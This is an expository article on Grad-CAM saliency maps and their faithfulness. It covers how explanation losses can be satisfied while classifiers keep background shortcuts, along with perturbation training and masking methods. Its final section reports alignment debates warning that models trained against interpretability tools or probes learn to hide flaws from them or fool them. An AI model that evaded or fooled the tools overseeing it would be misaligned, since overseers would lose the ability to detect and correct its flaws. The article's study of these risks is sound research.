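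The weakness of all these tests is that they show the network images unlike any it trained on. Zhang and Günther note that a black square adds sharp edges, which may resemble features of some class, and that blurring may not remove the information, because modern networks can often classify very blurred images. Confidence can therefore fall because the image was damaged rather than because evidence was removed. ROAD, a newer version of deletion, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

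Some scores are also easy to game. When a test keeps only the highlighted region and measures how much confidence the network loses, a map that highlights nearly everything scores well but explains nothing. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a deliberately absurd method called Fake-CAM that outperformed leading methods on existing metrics. Different kinds of test also give conflicting results. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, which failed the randomisation tests, beat plain gradients when they covered parts of the image with blurred patches.

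When the shortcut is known, replacing the background avoids some of these difficulties, because a gull on grass is still a plausible photograph. This tests whether the network relies on the background, so judging the map's faithfulness still requires comparing the result with the map.

### How training affects the maps

Two networks can make identical predictions and still have different Grad-CAM maps. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. In a ResNet, adding the same number v_k to every class's weight for feature map k changes all the scores by the same amount, but it also adds (1/Z) Σ_k v_k A_k(i, j) to every class's map before the ReLU.

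Suppose again that the waterbird map is (4, 1) and the landbird map is (4, 0), with the bird in the first cell and the water in the second. If the 4 comes from a feature that both classes weight equally, removing that weight from both leaves (0, 1) and (0, 0). The waterbird score is still one point higher than the landbird score, but the brightest cell of the waterbird map has moved from the bird to the water. Both waterbird maps correctly describe the waterbird score, but only the later one shows what decides between the classes.

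Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, showed this with two classifiers that had the same frozen layers and gave the same predictions. When images of several classes were placed in a grid, 65.7% of one classifier's positive heat for a class fell on the correct image, compared with 11.9% for the other. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network, but the argument about softmax applies to Grad-CAM too.

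Gairola and colleagues then trained the final layer with binary cross-entropy instead of ordinary cross-entropy. Binary cross-entropy scores each class separately, so adding the same amount to every class score changes the loss. The switch gave better-located maps across several kinds of pretraining and a range of explanation methods, and the tests included Grad-CAM. Better location doesn't prove faithfulness, but results also improved in deletion tests with two other methods. Using a larger network is less promising, since *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found no consistent gain.

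Adversarial training can also change how faithful a map is, though not reliably. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary and adversarial training using ROAD, where a higher score means a more faithful map:

| Dataset | Map | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Input gradients | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 |
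| CIFAR-10 | Input gradients | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette | Input gradients | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 |

But adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. The maps also became less stable in one respect, changing more relative to small changes in the network's output. A higher ROAD score may partly mean that the adversarially trained network is more sensitive to missing pixels, because the comparison changes both the network and the map.

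Bhusal and colleagues tested only maps computed at the input. It is still unknown whether adversarial training makes Grad-CAM more faithful, including in EGAT, which combines the two. EGAT's accuracy in new domains improved more when SmoothGrad replaced Grad-CAM.

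## How a network can lower the explanation loss and keep its shortcut

Training with an explanation loss can turn a faithful Grad-CAM map into a misleading one. If a network identifies gulls by the water around them, moving the map's highlighted area off the water may be easier than learning to recognise the bird, so the network can lower the loss while still relying on the water.

### Many networks fit the same maps

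A rough count suggests that many different networks could produce the same Grad-CAM maps. A 7 × 7 map has 49 numbers, so the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds give about 235,000, while a ResNet-50 has about 24 million weights. The count is rough because the classification loss also constrains the weights. Each cell in a map is also the sum of 2,048 weighted feature values. The explanation loss depends only on that sum, so different feature values can give the same loss.

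A small example shows how two of these networks can differ. Suppose an image has one cell over a bird and one over the background, and each class score is the sum of the two cells in that class's map. The network adds 1 to a class's score for the right kind of bird and 3 for the matching background:

| Image | Waterbird score | Landbird score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 4 | 0 | Waterbird |
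| Waterbird on land | 1 | 3 | Landbird |
| Landbird on land | 0 | 4 | Landbird |
| Landbird on water | 3 | 1 | Waterbird |

The background determines every prediction. For a waterbird on water, the waterbird map is [1, 3], which becomes [0.33, 1] when scaled to a maximum of 1. The mask is [1, 0], so the mean squared error is 0.72.

An earlier layer can remove this error by copying the water into the bird's cell. For each cell, let p be 1 if it contains any bird, g be 1 if it contains a waterbird, and w be 1 if the neighbouring cell contains water. One convolutional filter can then compute:

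max(0, g + 3w + 10p − 10)

In the bird's cell, p is 1, so the two tens cancel and the result is 1 + 3 = 4. In the water's cell, p is 0 and the result is 0. The map is now [4, 0], which scales to [1, 0] and matches the mask exactly. If a second filter does the same with land for the landbird class, every score in the table stays the same, so the network still makes the same mistakes.

An ordinary network can also carry background information in the bird's cell of the feature map, because its receptive fields are large, but the explanation loss rewards a network for doing so. The classification loss doesn't discourage this if every training bird is on its usual background, since the bird and the background both predict the label perfectly. Published work has changed networks' maps substantially with almost no change in accuracy.

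### A penalty that holds only at the training images

A network can also satisfy an explanation loss on every training image but behave differently on inputs that lie between those images. Heo, Piratla and colleagues studied this problem for Ross and colleagues' penalty on input gradients in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023).

For example, let u be the background's shade, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and suppose the training images contain only those two shades. If the background adds 3u² − 2u³ to the class score, the gradient is 6u − 6u², which is zero at both 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero on every training image. But changing the background from black to white still raises the score by 1.

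Heo and colleagues prove a related result for Gaussian processes, a statistical method that assigns probabilities to possible functions. They require the function's slope in the irrelevant direction to be zero at every training point, but the function can still change between those points. Their bound on this change shrinks only if the method strongly favours smooth functions, and smoothing also makes it harder for the function to respond to relevant features.

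They saw the same thing in a small neural network trained on points in a plane, where only the horizontal position should have mattered. The boundary between the classes was vertical at the training points but curved elsewhere. It became straight only when they strongly penalised large weights.

The proof doesn't cover Grad-CAM, which multiplies gradients by feature values. But a loss on Grad-CAM maps is also computed only at the training images, so it doesn't directly constrain how the network responds when the background changes.

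### Training on altered backgrounds

Heo and colleagues' solution is to change the irrelevant pixels during training and require the network to keep the right label. Let m be 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for the rest. The loss for an image x with label y is:

ℓ(f(x), y) + α × max over ε of ℓ(f(x + ε × m), y)

Each value in ε can range from −κ to κ, and α sets the weight of the second term. In the example with the black and white backgrounds, a κ of 1 would let training change black to white or white to black, so a network that relied on the shade would have a high loss.

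Finding the worst change exactly is usually impractical, so they tried three approximations:

- **Random noise** averages the loss over several random changes.
- **Adversarial search** takes seven gradient steps towards a change that raises the loss.
- **Interval bounds** calculate a range that must contain the network's output for every allowed change, then train on the worst end of that range.

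The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. In the digit images, half of each picture is a decoy that indicates the correct class in training but a wrong one in the test. The leaf images are the ones Schramowski and colleagues used, with the background replaced by a constant shade for the test. In the skin images, coloured patches appear only beside harmless lesions.

| Training method | Decoy digits (%) | Leaves (%) | Skin lesions (%) |
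|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Adversarial search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Adversarial search and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

A low explanation loss can be misleading, as the digit experiment shows. With the gradient penalty alone, the typical gradient on the decoy was 0.0023, compared with 6.7 for interval bounds. But the penalty had also shrunk the gradient on the digit. The decoy's gradient was 0.26 times the digit's with the penalty and 0.05 times with interval bounds. So the network with the much lower explanation loss depended more on the decoy, relative to the digit.

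Training on altered pixels also becomes less effective when many irrelevant pixels reveal the label. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model that has D irrelevant features, each equal to the label in training, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. After training with random noise, the relevant feature's weight is K/(K + D). If K is 10, the weight is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant features but about 0.01 with 1,000. This may explain why the combined methods did so well on the digits, where half the image is irrelevant.

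The digit results are somewhat optimistic, because the validation images used to choose settings had the same broken link between decoy and label as the test images. Most of the networks were also small. In a test with a pretrained ResNet-18 and six ImageNet classes, adding noise to the irrelevant regions lowered ERM's accuracy from 96.4% to 87.5%. When the network was trained with adversarial search and the gradient penalty, accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 93.8%.

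This protection takes more computation. On the skin images, training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ERM, adversarial search took 4.9 times as long, and using both took 7 times as long. Interval bounds took 2.2 times as long but work poorly on large networks.

### Checks that the loss didn't train

Changing the background would show that the network in the two-cell example still relies on the background. When land replaces the water behind a waterbird, the network's waterbird score drops from 4 to 1 and its prediction changes, although the scaled map is [1, 0] for both pictures.

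Heo and colleagues ran a similar check on skin images by replacing each coloured patch with its average colour, which made it look like skin. The lesions were harmless with or without the patch, so the predictions shouldn't have changed. These are the accuracies on those images:

| Training method | With patch (%) | Patch removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search | 99.0 | 62.2 |
| Interval bounds | 98.5 | 81.6 |
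| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 99.6 | 82.5 |

All three networks still seem to have used the patch, even though their training was meant to prevent it. The size of the effect is uncertain because accuracy with the patch removed had a standard deviation of 10 to 17 points across runs.

Another explanation method can help reveal the shortcut if it doesn't share the weakness of the one used in training. HiResCAM would miss the water in the two-cell example because it uses the same last-layer cells as Grad-CAM. A method that traces the score back to the pixels could reveal it. Heo and colleagues used SmoothGrad on the leaves and found that the ERM network relied heavily on the background, while the network trained with the gradient penalty used only a small part of the leaf. But SmoothGrad averages input gradients, so it isn't fully independent of a penalty on input gradients.

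Average accuracy can hide large changes within groups. On the skin images, the gradient penalty lowered average accuracy only from 77.3% to 76.4%. Accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. Measuring accuracy by group works only for shortcuts that somebody has labelled, whereas changing parts of the image can also test for a shortcut that somebody suspects later.

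### Masking the features before classification

A network can use a mask to control what its classifier receives, instead of being trained to produce a map that looks right. The mask then affects the prediction, because the classifier can't use what the mask removes.

AIM, the method from Alshami and colleagues, masks feature maps. An ordinary network first processes the whole image. At several of its layers, a small extra network selects which cells of the feature map to keep, and AIM sets the others to zero. AIM then combines the remaining features from these layers and uses them to classify the image. The extra networks learn from image labels alone, so nobody has to mark the object.

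Another loss controls the size of the masks. If r is the fraction of cells kept and τ is the target fraction, the loss is (r − τ)². During training, τ starts at 100% and gradually falls, usually to 25% or 35%.

Alshami and colleagues tested AIM on the harsher version of Waterbirds and on TravelingBirds, where each of 200 species has its own type of background in training and a random one in the test. The table shows the best AIM version for each network and test:

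| Test | Network | Without AIM (%) | With AIM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher Waterbirds, worst group | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 39.6 | 78.1 |
| Harsher Waterbirds, worst group | ResNet-50 | 41.3 | 52.2 |
| Harsher Waterbirds, worst group | ResNet-101 | 36.5 | 38.8 |
| TravelingBirds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 59.5 | 77.4 |
| TravelingBirds | ResNet-50 | 50.2 | 65.2 |
| TravelingBirds | ResNet-101 | 19.5 | 45.1 |

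The result for ConvNeXt-Tiny on Waterbirds is remarkable for a method that gets no information about where the bird is, but it doesn't carry over to the ResNets. The ResNet-50 result had a standard deviation of 9 points, and another version of AIM scored 40.1%, slightly below the network without AIM.

Much of AIM's improvement may come from the layers it adds rather than the cells its masks discard. On the ordinary Waterbirds test, AIM raised ConvNeXt-Tiny's worst-group accuracy from 81.6% to as much as 92.7%. One version, which had no target for the mask's size, kept about 71% of the cells and still reached 89.5%.

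AIM's accuracy was also only loosely related to its Grad-CAM maps. In one series of tests on ordinary Waterbirds, raising the target size from 10% to 40% cut the share of Grad-CAM heat on the bird from 84.3% to 41.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell only from 92.2% to 90.7%. On the harsher version, one set of masks nearly doubled accuracy to 77.1%, but the share of heat on the bird was 57.2%, the same as without AIM.

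Information leaks mainly in the way shown in the two-cell example. AIM removes cells after the network has processed the whole image, so a cell it keeps over the bird may already contain information about the water. Alshami and colleagues also tried masking the features between the network's stages, which would leave less opportunity for copying information between cells. When they masked all three stages, the masks stayed almost fully open, and accuracy on 200 bird species was 72.8%, compared with 88.8% for AIM.

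### Replacing pixels with noise

Masking the pixels instead prevents the classifier from copying the background into the bird's cell. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train one network to make the mask and a ResNet-18 to classify the result. With M as the mask, x as the image and N as random noise, the classifier receives:

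M × x + (1 − M) × N

The noise has the same mean and standard deviation as the image, so the result looks more natural than an image with blacked-out regions. The classifier also trains on the original image, and another loss keeps its features similar for both versions. Other losses encourage smooth masks with most values near 0 or 1.

Without the loss that limits the mask's size, the masks became almost entirely white and kept nearly the whole image. Training on classification alone therefore did little to make the network discard any of the image.

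Formby and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet and on a version in which they pasted the objects onto new backgrounds:

| Prediction | Ordinary ImageNet (%) | New backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 70.2 | 57.2 |
| Their network, whole image | 69.8 | 57.3 |
| Their network, masked image | 68.0 | 60.0 |

Masking raised accuracy by 2.7 points on images with new backgrounds but lowered it by 2.2 points on ordinary images. The same network gained almost nothing when it classified whole images, so the benefit comes from removing pixels at test time. Masking did more harm on small images, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.5% to 67.0%.

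Information about the background can still reach the classifier. The network that makes the mask receives the whole image, so it could keep the bird's head when the background is water and its tail when the background is land. The classifier could then infer the background from the mask's shape.

The noise could also reveal how bright the whole photograph was, even in a fully masked region, because its mean matches the image's. Partial masking leaks more. If the mask is 0.2 over 10,000 pixels of water whose average brightness differs from the image's mean by one standard deviation, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations remains after masking, while the noise averages out to about 0.008 standard deviations. A classifier could easily detect that difference. Intermediate mask values may be common, since the masks average about 0.5.

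Formby and colleagues say their masks show features that are sufficient for a prediction, not every feature the network uses. A sufficient feature can also be the wrong one. If water is enough to predict "waterbird", the mask can keep the water and remove the bird.

### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, disagree about a more general version of this problem. Tools that reveal how a model reaches its answers could help train better models, but using them in training may also produce models whose flaws the tools fail to detect.

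In the post *QAPR 3* (2022), Quintin Pope makes the case for studying such training. Pope expects that any future tool good enough to guide training will be imperfect, as heatmaps are now. Researchers can therefore use heatmaps to practise with imperfect tools and measure what goes wrong. Pope also thinks it is probably a good idea to train the model to depend on the regions its map highlights, which is close to what the masking methods do.

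Pope proposes a test of how easily a network can use features without an explanation tool detecting it. Researchers would mark every feature that could help with a task, then penalise the network for using them until the tool shows almost no reliance on them. If accuracy stays high, the network must be using information that the tool doesn't detect.

Grad-CAM would probably do badly on this test because its ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the two-cell example, the waterbird map for a waterbird on water is [4, 0] and the landbird map is [0, 0]. Suppose the network subtracts 5 from every cell of both maps. The scores become −6 and −10, so their difference and the predicted probabilities don't change. But every cell is now negative, so both finished maps are blank.

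Opponents argue that a tool used in training stops being independent evidence. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes a 2022 warning from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The post also quotes a 2025 warning that calls the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique", on the grounds that a model trained this way learns to hide the signs people need to see.

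The post agrees with both warnings for straightforward training of language models, but defends a possible exception modelled on the human brain. There, the tool reads the system's beliefs and its output affects the reward, but the reward directly updates only the system's desires. Training therefore doesn't directly push the beliefs into a form the tool can't read. A later correction to the post adds that the reward can still reinforce a way around the tool if the system happens to find one. An explanation loss on Grad-CAM lacks even this partial protection, because its gradient goes straight into the layers that produce the map.

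In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues for using them in training. It accepts that simple versions fail. A model trained directly against a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal values, learns to fool the probe. In its work on false statements by language models, Goodfire instead ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the result as a reward. It reports that the probe could still detect false statements in the trained model.

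The company Goodfire wants to split each training update into meaningful parts and apply only the wanted ones. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) says this differs from penalising a detected thought, but questions whether the difference is enough to avoid the problem. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) rejects a blanket ban on training with interpretability tools. It argues that the real danger is using every reliable tool in training, which leaves none for checking the result.

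Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. For a classifier trained on Grad-CAM maps, changing the background would be a better test than HiResCAM, because HiResCAM also fails to reveal the shortcut in the two-cell example.
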